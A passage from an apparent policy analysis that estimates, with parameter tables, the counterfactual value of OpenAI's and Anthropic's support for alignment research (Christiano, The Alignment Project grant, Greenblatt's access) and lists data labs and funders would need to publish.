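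| g, fraction produced without one | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 35, 31 | Guess |
| m, value of the freed money | 0, 10, 20 | 25, 43 | Guess |
| c, other use of OpenAI's resources | −10, 10, 30 | 54, 14 | Guess |

Q changes the answer most. If his work did as much harm as the middle estimate assumes it did good, OpenAI's support was worth −36. This assumes that equal shares of the harm and the good would have happened anyway, which Christiano disputes.

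D can also be negative when the research was good. If he would have produced theory worth 20% more at another institution, f is 1.2 and D is −11. This is possible because he considered theory his greatest strength, but he also thought that working with real systems had improved his theoretical work.

The choice of baseline affects f. If no lab had supported safety researchers, nobody could have offered Christiano a model like GPT-3, so f would probably be closer to 0.4 and D would be about 61. Only a is supported by good evidence, but it has little effect on D compared with f, so more research into Christiano's other job offers would not settle the argument between Pace and Manheim.

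### Estimating the value of OpenAI's £5.6 million

For the grant to The Alignment Project, the natural unit of value is one average project in the fund, and each costs about £450,000. OpenAI's money paid for about 12 marginal projects, and Q is their total value. With the middle inputs, D is 4.4 average projects, which would cost about £2 million.

| Input | Low, middle, high | D at low and high | Basis |
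|---|---|---|---|
| Q, value of the added projects | 3, 7.5, 12 | 2.1, 6.7 | Guess about how well reviewers rank proposals |
| a, chance that another funder would have paid | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 | 4.3, 4.6 | Partly evidence, since UK AISI left 41 shortlisted proposals unfunded |
| f, fraction produced with a replacement | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 4.9, 4.2 | Partly evidence, since most of the work needs only money |
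| g, fraction produced without one | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 5.5, 2.8 | Guess informed by studies of other sciences |
| m, value of the freed money | 2, 5, 8 | 3.5, 5.3 | Guess |
| c, other use of OpenAI's money | −1, 1, 5 | 6.4, 0.4 | Guess |

Whether another funder would have paid, which is what people usually argue about, makes almost no difference here, because that funder's money would have done about as much good elsewhere as it would have in place of OpenAI's.

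D depends much more on what OpenAI would otherwise have done with its $7.5 million. D falls to 0.4 if the money would otherwise have done as much good as five average projects, perhaps in OpenAI's own alignment research, and becomes negative if it would have done more good than about 5.4 average projects.

A follow-up of the 41 refused applicants would help. If they did 48% of their proposed work anyway, as the middle inputs imply, and the margin of error were 15 points, this source of uncertainty would give a plausible range of 3.3 to 5.5. Not knowing c produces a wider range.

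### Estimating the value of access for one researcher

Greenblatt's 2024 project at Anthropic is the best available example of employee-level access. If the study with that access is worth 100 units, D is 38 with the middle inputs. These units are not comparable with those used for Christiano's work.

| Input | Low, middle, high | D at low and high | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, value of the study | 20, 100, 200 | 4, 81 | Guess |
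| a, chance of support from elsewhere | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 41, 35 | Evidence, since Redwood had already supported most of the work |
| f, fraction produced with that support but without the access | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 65, 11 | Partly evidence, since he had almost finished before he got access |
| g, fraction produced without either | 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 40, 35 | Guess |
| m, value of the freed money | 0, 0, 10 | 38, 47 | Partly evidence, since Anthropic paid him little |
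| c, other use of Anthropic's staff time | 1, 5, 25 | 42, 18 | Guess |

The value of the study (Q) matters most, followed by how much of it Greenblatt could have produced without the access (f). Anthropic can't know Q when it chooses a researcher, but it could learn more about f afterwards. For example, it could show one group of experts only the results obtained before the access and another group the complete study, then ask both how strongly they believe the main finding. If readers of the early results were nearly as convinced as readers of the complete study, the access added little.

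Staff time becomes important when the project is modest. If a study is worth 20 units and takes staff away from work worth 25, D is −16, even though the researcher produces a better paper than she could have written outside. A lab that opened its systems to many more people could easily end up with a negative D unless it also hired staff to help them. The high value of one successful visit is therefore a poor estimate of the value of the next ten.

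### Data that labs and funders would have to publish

Better estimates would need records from everyone involved in a project.

| Who would publish it | What they would publish | What it would help estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Labs and funders that give grants | Scores, decisions and dates, and what funded and refused applicants did over the next 18 months | The share of work that would have happened anyway |
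| Labs that give access | Who had what access and when, why it ended, which requests they refused, and how much staff time it took | f and c |
| Labs with fellowships | What fellows and narrowly rejected applicants did before and afterwards | Whether the programme adds people to the field |
| Other funders | Which lab-supported projects they would have paid for, and which projects were next on their lists | a and m |
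| Researchers | What access and money a project needed, and which projects they gave up | f |

Employers would also have to help. Thomas-Walters points out that anyone who wants to know whether someone equally good would otherwise have taken a fellow's post has to ask employers, not fellows. Employers often know who came second. Asking them matters more as training programmes grow. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research fellowships in 2026. That probably means many junior posts have a good second candidate.

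Applicants gave their details to get a grant or a fellowship, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters therefore recommends that programmes ask past applicants for consent or document a legitimate interest under data protection law, and that they replace names with codes before the analysis. Future application forms could include a tick box for this consent. A programme should also announce its measures of success before anyone looks at the data, to stop it from publishing only flattering results.

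Some of the most useful facts would take little work to publish. OpenAI could disclose which budget its $7.5 million came from. UK AISI could publish combined, anonymous results for the projects it would have dropped without that money.
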